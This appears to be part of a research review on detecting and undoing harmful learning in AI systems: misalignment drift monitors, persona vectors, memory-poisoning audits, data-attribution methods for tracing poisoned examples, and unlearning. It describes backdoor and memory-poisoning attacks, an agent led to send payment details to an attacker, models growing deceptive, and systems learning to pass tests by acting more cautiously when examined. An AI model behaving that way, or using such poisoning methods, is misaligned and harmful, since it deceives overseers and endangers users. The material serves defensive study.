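"Misaligned" can refer to several changes in a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately, each as a change from the base model, and uses matched harmless training as a control. Deception increased most consistently, but the size and pattern of the changes varied considerably between models. Answers also became less coherent in every model, so a single misalignment score could reflect both malice and incoherence. The study used language models as judges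 and did only one training run for each combination of model and data.

Frequent testing may catch the problem early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five steps during 40-step training runs on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill before any misalignment appeared, and stopping early worked in all four model families. Developers can use this result when a training run has a planned end, which a system that learns from its users lacks. The study also doesn't show whether many short, safe updates would add up to one long, harmful run.

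*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how deep the effect goes. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. But once the researchers evened out surface features of the data while keeping its meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some of the reported behaviour may therefore reflect how researchers write their training data and tests. Training signals, such as the size of the weight adjustments, did not reliably coincide with the change in behaviour, which makes it harder to detect the onset without testing behaviour.

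Corrupting the data for one task can also harm a system's performance on earlier tasks and its capacity to learn new ones. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, found this in models that learn one task after another. The attacker corrupted the images for a single task and had no access to the model or any other task. They propose detecting a poisoned task from its task vector, the difference between the model's weights before and after learning the task.

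### Persona vectors

If harmful training shifts a model's general character, a developer could try to measure that shift directly. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to do so in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, that corresponds to a trait such as malice. To find it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations:

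v = mean(h | trait shown) − mean(h | trait suppressed)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model. To track drift, they give each new checkpoint the same prompts and calculate how far its average activations have moved along v since the first checkpoint:

d(t) = (h̄ₜ − h̄₀) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) when it shows malice and (1, 1) when it suppresses it. The vector is then (2, 0). If an update moves the usual activations from (1.2, 0.5) to (1.7, 2.0), the drift towards malice is 0.5. The larger change in the second activation doesn't affect the score.

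The malice vector can also flag training data before an update. For each example, the developer measures the activations for the answer in the data and for the answer the current model would give to the same prompt. If the data's answer lies further along the vector, training on the example is likely to make the model more malicious. The developer can average this difference over a dataset or use it to rank individual examples. A polite sentence with a false helpline number would hardly stand out, because its tone matches the model's own.

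*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested drift detection with a malice vector built from 1,000 pairs of responses and 20 test prompts. Two of the statistical models that converted drift into an alarm had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% and missed 15% to 17% of dangerous cases. At that rate, a developer whose product had a new checkpoint every five hours would get a false alarm about every two and a half days. A monitor that tracked seven traits balanced misses and false alarms better than the single vector did.

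A drift score is useful only if the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes, and there is some evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in a model's initial training still steered its behaviour after all later stages. Harmful training may also act through similar parts of different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found that three of the five most important attention heads (components that move information between words) were the same in every model it examined.

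*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a model's overall map of traits survives further training. It also found that the standard procedure for extracting trait vectors fails for some traits because the model resists showing them, although a vector from a related model can sometimes be used instead. Nobody appears to have checked whether one set of vectors stays accurate through months of learning from users.

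### Audits of retrieved memories

Memory is usually readable, but reading a record doesn't always reveal how it will affect the agent's behavior. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One that looks suspicious is harmless, while another that looks routine causes the agent to send the customer's payment details to an attacker. Changing the routine-looking memory is the only change that prevents the theft.

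DriftGuard learns to recognise such records from experiments with replays. The researchers return an agent to the moment before an action and have a language model rewrite one memory, removing suspected harmful content and keeping the rest. They then run the task to its end twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one, and record four yes-or-no results:

- whether the agent's next action changed
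- whether a successful attack disappeared
- whether a rule violation disappeared
- whether a failed task succeeded

The researchers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. This would be too slow in a live product because every memory needs its own replay, so they train a model with 7 billion weights to predict the four results from information available before the action. The highest of the four predicted probabilities is the memory's risk score.

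The table compares DriftGuard with the strongest baseline, Claude Opus 5 given a few worked examples. The agent under attack used GPT-5.6 Luna. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged memories that are harmful, averaged as the detector flags more memories. Random guessing would score the share of all memories that are harmful.

| Benchmark | Harmful share of memories | Average precision, Opus 5 | Average precision, DriftGuard | Harmful memories DriftGuard catches at a 10% false-alarm rate |
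|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 73% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 55% |

DriftGuard beat every baseline, but harmful memories are still hard to isolate when they are rare. If memories were harmful at the same rate as in MPBench, 41 out of 1,000 would be harmful. At a 10% false-alarm rate, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of those 41, along with 96 harmless memories.

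When DriftGuard flags a memory, the system rewrites it and carries on, so false alarms do less harm than they would in a queue for human reviewers. On the Mem2ActBench benchmark, attacks that lay dormant until a trigger succeeded in 77.4% of cases without a defence, 11.7% with A-MemGuard, the best competing defence, and 3.3% with DriftGuard. DriftGuard also raised the share of tasks completed from 11.5% to 56.1%. It added about 1.5 seconds to each task, compared with 6.2 for A-MemGuard. But the researchers tuned its alarm threshold separately for each benchmark, and they warn that it may not stay safe in new settings or against new attacks.

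Two features of the method would make the false helpline number hard to catch. If the number is in both a customer note and a reply template, rewriting only one leaves the other to mislead the agent, so the replay shows no effect. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't capture such interactions between entries. The rewriting model is also told to preserve benign facts, so it may keep the false number because it looks like one.

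An audit of this kind also depends on knowing what the agent retrieved. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examined detectors that read only the log of an agent's tool calls. If the agent looks things up in memory with a tool, the log includes the lookup. In all 289 successful attacks of this kind, a lookup came before the agent sent data to the attacker. If the surrounding software places memories directly in the model's context, the log contains no lookup. In one comparison with GPT-4.1, the pattern of a lookup followed by sending data appeared in all 80 successful attacks with logged lookups and in none of the 141 without them. The agent Hermes loads its memory automatically, so it would presumably fall into the second group.

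Even when the pattern appears, it is weak evidence of an attack. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address and sends an email produces the same sequence. Across 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real. Leong also tried checking the recipient, but that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks combined still flagged 45%.

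Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the advice. A classifier built on it had seemed excellent, with an AUC of 0.99, but that figure measured how well it separated successful attacks from failed ones, not how well it separated attacks from ordinary work. The blind spot is simpler to fix because existing monitoring tools can record the software's own retrievals alongside the agent's tool calls.

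### Why a passed test expires

Test results for state S(0) may not hold after 500 updates, because users then interact with S(500), which may answer the same questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that live monitors often have the same problem, because developers calibrate them on the released model. A monitor of the model's written reasoning may later raise alarms about things the model has learned to handle correctly, or miss new kinds of failure.

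Testing every version of a system is impractical when each user's copy learns separately. With a million users and 30,000 trials per copy, one round of testing would take 30 billion conversations. Repeated testing can also affect what it measures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that test conversations may enter the learning data and teach the system to pass the tests. A system could also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than users' questions.

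Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops by running copies through long simulated histories and pausing learning at intervals to test each copy. The results would be used to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will develop. This may fail if tiny differences in experience grow into large differences in behaviour, or if rare histories lead to a bad state that no simulation reached. The simulations can therefore prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out, however many runs are harmless. The proposal remains largely untested.

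Short tests are especially misleading when harm is delayed. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, in which gradual drift and backdoors could pass checks that looked at one step at a time and showed up only in later interactions. More than half of Yang and colleagues' Memora runs with stored earlier conversations contained no affected task. Those runs averaged about 22 sessions, so an operator could have watched a whole run without learning that the agent was vulnerable. Weight updates can also have delayed effects. Most of the lives with Kongsilp's third judge collapsed only after the first two weeks.

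Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can also miss slow change. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of dangerous requests, each update lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points, and an alarm sounds only if a new checkpoint is more than one point worse than the last. The alarm never sounds, but after 100 updates, about three weeks at one every five hours, the assistant refuses only 70%. If the operator instead compares each checkpoint with the version that evaluators originally tested, the alarm sounds at the sixth update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits of this kind, with a new evaluation whenever a system drifts too far from its tested state. But useful learning also moves a system away from that state, so after some months most of the measured distance may come from changes the operator wanted.

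## How can harmful behaviour be traced to what taught it?

An alarm shows that a system has learned something harmful, but not what taught it. To find the source, an operator can follow the provenance record back from the bad answer, through whatever the system derived from each item, or estimate each item's influence. Influence is how much the behaviour would change if the system had never learned that item. The record might show that a conversation containing a false helpline number went into Tuesday's update, but not whether it changed any answers. An influence estimate might identify that conversation as the cause, but the operator couldn't tell from the estimate who wrote it.

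### Following the record

Each memory or training item needs a few details attached before anyone can trace it. The table shows these details for a note that contains the false number.

| Detail | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chat with a customer | Separates customers' claims from company information |
| Time | 3 June, 14:10 | Shows which later answers the note could have affected |
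| Author | Customer account 4471; note written by the assistant | Leads to other items from the same account |
| Parent items | Message 12 of the chat | Leads back to the original wording |
| Updates that used it | Adapter version 88 | Shows which checkpoints may carry the error |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do. They describe a full record as a graph whose points are either items, such as messages, memories and answers, or steps, such as a search or a tool call. The links show how one led to another. The graph follows PROV-DM, a web standard for describing items, the activities that produced them and whoever was responsible.

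The scheme separates what influenced an answer from what supports it, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. For example, the assistant might cite the company's contact page for a number it took from a customer's note. An investigator who checked only the citation would miss the note.

Merging memories can make it hard or impossible to trace a false claim to its source. Suppose an assistant has three notes about the helpline: one from the company website with the opening hours, one from a customer with the false number, and one from another customer about long waits. If it merges them into a single note that lists only the assistant as its author, an investigator can't use that note to trace the number further back. If the new note lists all three original notes, the investigator can continue, but has to read all three to find where the number came from. Merging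 ten such notes produces a note with 30 possible sources, and merging ten of those produces one with 300.

The assistant could instead keep a separate link for each claim in the note, but the model would have to identify which words came from which parent, and it could get this wrong. An attacker who can edit a memory may also be able to edit its history. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that reveal tampering, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete chain from source to answer.

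The record can show that adapter version 88 was trained on 5,000 conversations, including the one with the false number, but it can't show which of them changed the answer. The operator has to estimate each conversation's influence on the answer to find that out.

### Leaving out one item

The most direct measure of influence is leave-one-out. Let v(S) be the probability that the system gives the false number after learning the set of items S, and let D be everything it has learned. The influence of item i is

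LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D without i)

If the assistant gives the false number 80% of the time with a note and 10% without it, the note's influence is 70 percentage points. When the note is in a memory store, the operator can measure this by hiding the note and replaying the question. When the item was trained into the model's weights, the operator has to retrain the model without it, and repeat the retraining for each other suspected item.

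Leave-one-out fails when two items teach the same thing. Suppose memories A and B both state the false number and either is enough to mislead the assistant:

| Memories present | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |

Removing memory A doesn't change the error because B remains, so A's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason, even though the two memories together cause the whole error.

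The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It averages what each item contributes when the items are added one at a time, over every possible order. Whichever of A and B comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each memory therefore gets a score of one half, and the scores add up to the full effect.

Deleting A alone would still change nothing, even though its score is one half, so a memory's score doesn't show how much harm deleting it would remove. Scores also shrink as copies multiply. Each of 100 copies gets only 1% and may fall below an alarm threshold unless the operator groups them first. The calculation also quickly becomes too large to do in full, since five memories have 32 possible combinations and 30 have more than a billion.

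### Influence functions

Retraining a large model once for each training example is impractical. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, an older statistical tool, to estimate the result without retraining. If the model trained on n items, removing one changes the loss on the false answer by approximately

(1/n) g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_item

Loss measures how unlikely the model finds an answer, so a positive result means that the false answer would be less likely without the item. The terms are:

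- g_answer, the gradient for the false answer, which shows how its loss would respond to a small change in each weight
- g_item, the same for the training item
- H, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move away from their trained values

At the end of training, the average gradient over all the items is ideally zero. Removing one item shifts that average by g_item/n. Multiplying this shift by H⁻¹ gives the resulting change in the weights, which is larger where the loss is flatter. Multiplying that change by g_answer gives the effect on the loss for the false answer. With a single weight, gradients of 2 and 3, a Hessian of 0.5 and 1,000 training items, removing the item raises that loss by 2 × 3 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.012.

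The estimate is less reliable if training stopped before the training items' pulls on the weights balanced, or if removing the item would change the model substantially. It is also hard to compute for large models, because the full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to avoid computing the full Hessian, including approximating it, compressing the gradients, adding up their effects over the course of training, and retraining on random subsets of the data.

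### Clearing innocent data in groups

A single poisoned example often has little effect because the attack depends on many together. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for groups of examples that together caused the attack. When they tried influence functions on a standard backdoor in an image classifier, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69%. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

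Their own method needs the model, all its training data and one input that the model classified wrongly. It works by ruling out innocent data:

1. Give each training example a fingerprint. The fingerprint is the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about the example, meaning equal probabilities for every class.
2. Use the fingerprints to divide the data into two clusters.
3. Make the model approximately unlearn one cluster. The researchers briefly retrain it to have no opinion about that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest.
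4. Check the wrong answer again. If the model is at least as confident in it as before, the cluster was not to blame.
5. Set the innocent cluster aside, divide the remaining data in two and repeat. When no further cluster can be cleared, the remaining examples are the suspects.

In one backdoor test, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (a probability of about 98%), because poisoned examples then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91 (about 0.1%). The gap is so wide that the method only needs to label each cluster as poisoned or clean.

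Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method identified poisoned examples with at least 98.4% precision and at least 96.8% recall. Most of the poisoned examples it missed seem to have been harmless. In one test, removing the missed examples and repeating the attack reduced the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples reduced it by 1.02%.

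Shan and colleagues also tested attacks that used disguised data. Adding 10,000 decoys to one attack reduced tracing precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

These tests used image and malware classifiers, where a neutral output gives every class the same probability. Step 3 has no equally simple target for a chatbot, because it can write endless different answers. The method also requires the operator to still have all the training data.

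### Tracing to users

An operator may need to know which user taught the system something harmful, as well as which example did. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) is designed for organisations that train a model together using cryptography to hide their data from one another. It gives each organisation a responsibility score without revealing scores for individual records.

During training, the system saves several checkpoints. After a wrong answer, it scores each training example z by

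score(z) = Σ ηₜ cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(wrong answer))

Here gₜ is a gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training step. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A high score means that learning the example pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An organisation's score is the average score of its highest-scoring examples (32 in the main image tests), so that thousands of ordinary records don't drown out a few poisoned ones.

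This avoids the problem with duplicates, because if two organisations submit the same poisoned example, both copies get the same high score. Rose and colleagues prove that removing one organisation's data and retraining can fail when another organisation has the same data, even if the retraining is perfect. Suppose eight organisations have clean data and two have identical poisoned data, and some model can fit both kinds as well as it could fit either alone. Removing one poisoned dataset reduces the poisoned share from 2 in 10 to 1 in 9, but the same models still fit best, so the attack survives and the organisation whose data was removed appears innocent.

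The researchers tested ten organisations, of which one to four were malicious. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1% of scores after innocent errors would exceed it. The table shows how many malicious organisations UTrace caught in the image tests.

| Attack | One malicious organisation | Four malicious organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor (BadNets) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Mislabelling one kind of image (Subpopulation) | 72.2% | 24.0% |
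| Subtly altered images with correct labels (Witches' Brew) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Backdoor using correctly labelled images (Sleeper Agent) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In every Witches' Brew test, the organisation with the highest UTrace score was malicious, even when no score was high enough to trigger the alarm. An investigator could therefore use the ranking to decide whom to examine first, but wouldn't have enough evidence to accuse anyone.

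Unlearning each organisation's data in turn worked better than UTrace against Sleeper Agent, but attackers could fool it more easily. Against a backdoor with deliberately noisy labels, it caught 22% of lone attackers, while UTrace caught 99%.

These tests had at most 20 users, far fewer than a chat product has. If the same false-alarm rate applied to a million accounts, UTrace would wrongly flag about 1,000 users after a single bad answer.

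### Starting from one bad answer

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing an attack rather than identifying an attacker. The method also starts with one affected input, but it measures how influence scores change when that input changes. The researchers blur, rotate or recolour the image and pair it with a random label. This breaks the connection the attacker created, so the influence of the poisoned examples drops. The influence of clean examples changes less predictably. The method flags an example if its influence drops sharply under nearly all the changes.

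In six tests on small images, retraining without the flagged examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% every time. The next-best methods did so in three. But only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged examples were poisoned. In one test, the method caught all 125 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 by flagging roughly 4,300. Removing that many clean images may be acceptable for cleaning the data, because the model stayed nearly as accurate without them, but the list would be useless for identifying which images were poisoned.

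More evidence improved precision, from 49% with one affected input to 67% with five in another backdoor test, although using ten added almost nothing further. The kind of evidence also matters, because starting from a known poisoned training example sometimes failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that poisoned examples are only weakly connected to each other, but all of them push towards the wrong answer. Even if the retailer knows of one bad conversation, it should therefore still investigate the false answers customers received.

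### Auditing an agent's memory

Memories are easier to test because the operator can remove one without retraining anything. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to investigate attacks in which a user plants memories through ordinary conversation. After a harmful answer, it replays the question with one retrieved memory removed at a time and measures how much the harm falls. This leave-one-out method can miss memories that support each other.

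MemAudit therefore adds a second score for how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It rescales both scores, weights the replay score at 0.6 and the contradiction score at 0.4, and deletes the memories with the highest totals. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4o succeeded before and after deletion.

| Memories deleted by | Quiz questions, 20% of memories poisoned | Online shopping, 15% poisoned |
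|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 70% | 83% |
| Random choice | 74% | 87% |
| Replay score only | 32% | 48% |
| Contradiction score only | 46% | 47% |
| Both scores | 0% | 0% |

The method failed when poisoned memories became more common. When 25% of memories were poisoned, attacks on quiz questions still succeeded 60% of the time after deletion. With 24% poisoned, attacks on the shopping agent succeeded 87% of the time after deletion, slightly more often than before it. Removing one poisoned memory left others that had the same effect, and because the poisoned memories were consistent with each other, they no longer looked unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the whole memory store in such cases.

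The zeros in the table probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the weight of 0.6 as the best of four they tried on the same tasks. Quiz attacks still succeeded 34% of the time with a weight of 0.4 and 29% of the time with a weight of 0.8. The results for DeepSeek, another model, are inconsistent. One table in the paper gives 10% after deletion, and another gives 0% for what appears to be the same test.

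A retailer could have trouble with far fewer poisoned memories. If two notes contain the false helpline number, replay may fail to identify either as the cause. The contradiction score helps only if the memory store also contains the correct number, because the two notes agree with each other. The audit also depends on someone recognising that the answer was wrong, and on a log of what the assistant retrieved or a way to reconstruct it.

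### Evidence from large language models

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, tests whether influence scores help with practical tasks such as choosing training data, filtering toxic text and finding the source of a fact. Researchers disagree about how well these scores work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that BM25, an ordinary text search method, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

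If a model gives out a false helpline number, investigators can start by searching the training conversations for its digits. Searching for text would be much less useful for a habit such as flattery, which has no fixed wording. It would also fail for traits passed on through subliminal learning, where the training data can consist entirely of numbers.

A high influence score can mislead too. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on language model training data didn't check whether high-scoring examples had the property in question. An example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the answer. If conversations about the helpline all begin with the same greeting, for instance, they might score highly because of the greeting rather than the number.

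Some newer methods avoid calculating a gradient for every training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one optimised by gradient descent and the other by gradient ascent, and looks for training examples whose loss differs between them. It reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. Retraining is the right comparison, but it takes too much compute to repeat routinely on the largest models.

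Harmful behaviour is harder to trace in reinforcement learning because the training examples are not fixed. The model learns from its own attempts, and each update changes the attempts it makes next. Leaving out one early attempt could therefore change all the later data, and an influence function for a fixed dataset does not account for this effect.

The cause of harmful behaviour may lie in the reward or the rule that selects training examples, rather than in the examples themselves. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls because the company discarded examples that contained them, so the model received no penalty for them. Searching the remaining examples would not have revealed the fault, which was in the selection rule. An investigator therefore needs a record of the reward and the selection rule as well as the data.

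### Feedback averaged over many users

Even with a fixed dataset, one update usually combines feedback from many people. In ordinary gradient descent, a batch of B examples changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B

Here η is the learning rate and g₁ to g_B are the gradients of the individual examples. Many different batches can produce the same change. With a single weight, gradients of 3 and −1 from two users have the same average as gradients of 1 and 1. An operator who keeps only the new weights can't tell whether the change came from one user or from both equally.

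If the operator has kept the individual examples, it can recalculate their gradients. But the harmful behaviour may not come from any single example. If 1,000 customers each reward a slightly flattering answer, each accounts for about a thousandth of the effect, which may be too small to distinguish from random variation in training. UTrace's method of averaging a user's strongest examples would not help much, since no user's examples stand out. Finding that the reward favours flattery would be more useful than identifying the 1,000 customers.

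An early training example may change which answers customers see and therefore which ones they reward, so part of its influence reaches the model in later updates, through other people's feedback. A score of the example's influence at one checkpoint misses that part.

### Logs, privacy and deletion

A log that kept every conversation indefinitely, along with each user's identity, would be the most useful for tracing but would also pose the greatest risk to privacy. Rose and colleagues note that privacy laws may require organisations to delete data after a model has trained on it, and that some of the data may no longer be available when an investigation begins.

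UTrace deals with this by storing compressed gradients instead of the original data. It multiplies a gradient u by a random matrix G to make a much shorter list of numbers, called a sketch. For any two gradients u and v, the matrix has the property that

E[(Gu)ᵀ(Gv)] = uᵀv

On average, comparing two sketches gives the same result as comparing the full gradients. At four bytes per number, a full gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, while a sketch of 1,000 numbers takes up 4 kilobytes. Sketches of a million examples at ten checkpoints would take up about 40 gigabytes.

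To use sketches, the operator must decide which checkpoints to save before knowing what the attack will be, and may miss the point at which the model learned the harmful behaviour. With only a sketch, an investigator can identify a suspicious example but not read it, which makes it difficult to tell fraud from a mistake. Sketches are also derived from people's data, and Rose and colleagues warn that scores for individual examples could reveal whether a particular record was in the training set. This is one reason UTrace reports scores only for whole organisations.

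Deletion can also break provenance. Suppose the assistant copies the false number from a chat into a reply template, and the customer then deletes the chat. If the retailer erases all record of the chat, an investigator can no longer trace the template to its source. The retailer could instead keep a marker with the time, a coded account number and links to derived items, but none of the chat's text. An investigator could then find the template and other items from the same account. But the marker would still show that the customer had a conversation at that time, and anyone who could decode the account number could identify them. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.

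### Cause and intent

Finding the item that taught a system something harmful doesn't prove that anyone meant to cause harm. If a fraudster and a customer who misread a letter type the same sentence containing a false number, the two messages have the same gradient and the same influence. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as who owns the number or whether several new accounts gave it on the same day.

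Someone could also frame an innocent person. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might create an error that leads the investigation to another data provider. They say that operators need reliable provenance before blaming anyone, and that a person should confirm the finding before any lasting decision. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report bad answers are honest, but note that a dishonest person could choose which errors to report so as to incriminate a data owner.

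*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A company that wanted to blame a supplier could try several methods and publish only the result that implicated the supplier. Choosing the method before the investigation, or publishing the results of every method tried, would make this harder.

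Data planted to cause harmful behaviour can also turn out not to cause it. In one test by Li and colleagues, attackers had planted 500 altered images. Removing about 100 of them, along with the innocent images the method had flagged, ended the attack. Removing the other 400 instead left the attack fully effective.

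## How much of the harm can be undone?

An operator who has traced a fault, or at least dated it, can choose among several remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a memory | The record | Almost nothing | Summaries, templates and notes that drew on it |
| Remove an adapter | Harm that lies only in that adapter | Everything else the adapter learned | Harm in the base model or in memory |
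| Roll back | A checkpoint from before the harm began | All learning since then | Bad items in the saved data and in memory |
| Retrain without the bad data | All the training data and a full list of bad items | A whole training run | The effect of every bad item missed |
| Retrain only the affected part | Data that the developer divided up in advance, and the same list | Part of a training run | The same |
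| Approximate unlearning | Usually some or all of the bad items | A small part of a training run and often some accuracy | Traces that ordinary tests may miss |

### Rolling back 48 updates

Suppose the retailer's assistant updates its weights every five hours, and the operator discovers after ten days that it is giving out a false helpline number. By then it has had 48 updates. If the first one introduced the number, rollback discards all 48, along with the useful things the assistant learned from them. Rollback can be quick when the old checkpoint is ready to run. OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o, for example, took about a day.

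The loss is smaller if the fault began later. An operator who has kept every checkpoint can test the middle one, see which half of the period contains the first bad update, and repeat the test within that half. Six tests are enough for 48 updates. But if the fault shows up in only 1 of 10,000 conversations, each test takes about 30,000 conversations, or about 180,000 for all six. The search works only if the fault persists once it appears. A slow drift has no first bad checkpoint, so the operator has to decide how much drift to accept.

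After rolling back, the operator could remove the bad conversation from the saved data and train the old checkpoint on the rest. This would recover much of the useful learning, but the remaining data would not be fully clean. Suppose each update used 2,000 conversations and the bad one was in the first batch. The other 47 batches contain 94,000 conversations, all with an assistant that had already learned the false number. If the number came up in 1% of them, it would appear in 940 conversations, including some where an honest customer complained that nobody answered the line and others where the customer thanked the assistant for the number.

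The operator can remove those 940 conversations by searching for the digits. A search like that doesn't work for flattery, and the assistant would learn to flatter again from ten days of customers' reactions to flattering answers. The only sure way to exclude such effects is to discard every conversation with the contaminated assistant, which leaves the operator with a plain rollback.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the saved answers came from the contaminated model. If that model gave an answer with probability 0.5 and the restored model would give it with probability 0.01, a standard correction multiplies the answer's weight in training by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Many of the saved conversations then have little effect on the restored model. The operator could have the restored model answer the old questions again, but it would have no customer feedback on the new answers.

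### Retraining only the affected part

The term "machine unlearning" dates to 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* proposed systems that could forget an item and everything derived from it. A colleague of theirs had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Google kept sending the colleague news about the show even after he deleted the search from his history.

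If a model depends on its training data only through a few sums, an example's influence can be removed by subtracting its contribution from those sums and recalculating the model. Suppose a simple program estimates how often customers give the number 02 by dividing two counts, 30 mentions out of 100. Subtracting one false mention from both counts gives 29/99, exactly what the program would have calculated without that mention. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this kind of subtraction took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

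Nobody can simply subtract a conversation from a neural network, because the adjustment from each example depends on the weights at that moment, which depend on all the earlier examples. Removing one early conversation would slightly change every later adjustment.

Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) scheme reduces the retraining needed for exact removal. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each one. If a bad conversation is in the seventh slice of shard 3, the developer returns that shard's model to the checkpoint before that slice and retrains from there without the conversation. The other models don't need retraining because they never used the conversation.

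The saving disappears quickly when bad items are scattered. With ten shards and m bad items placed at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − 0.9ᵐ

That is 10% for one item, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. The developer can do better by putting all of one account's conversations in the same shard, so that twenty bad items from one fraudster affect only that shard.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) tested SISA on language models that summarise documents. With ten shards and 10% of the training data poisoned, SISA removed the harmful behaviour in 76.1% of cases and took 22 minutes. Retraining one model from scratch removed it in every case and took 18 minutes. At that level of poisoning, every shard would have contained poisoned examples, so SISA would have had to retrain all of them and could save little work.

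Learning from users also weakens the isolation that SISA depends on. Customers see the combined answer of all the shard models, so a false number in shard 3 can end up in a conversation that is later added to shard 8. Retraining shard 3 would not remove the number from shard 8.

### Approximate unlearning

Retraining takes too long for many large models, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the finished weights instead. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the bad examples:

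θ ← θ + α∇L(bad examples)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size and L for the loss. Each step makes the false helpline number less likely, but nothing in the formula makes the correct number more likely than some other wrong one.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that judged whether film reviews were positive. Even with the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training, no method matched retraining across the attacks.

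In one test, 2.5% of the training images were designed to make the classifier worse at everything, and its accuracy was 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. Gradient ascent instead reduced it to 10%, which is chance for ten kinds of image. Which method worked better depended on the attack. Further clean training usually failed against poison aimed at particular images, while gradient ascent helped in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

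Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a common test can make unlearning look successful when it isn't. The test, called membership inference, checks whether the model still finds an example suspiciously familiar. Their alternative hides faint random noise ξ in some training images and later calculates

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

Here g measures how the loss responds to small changes in the original image, and ε is the strength of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, the average of I over many images is zero. Most of the methods did well on the standard test, but the noise test detected traces of the noise after every one.

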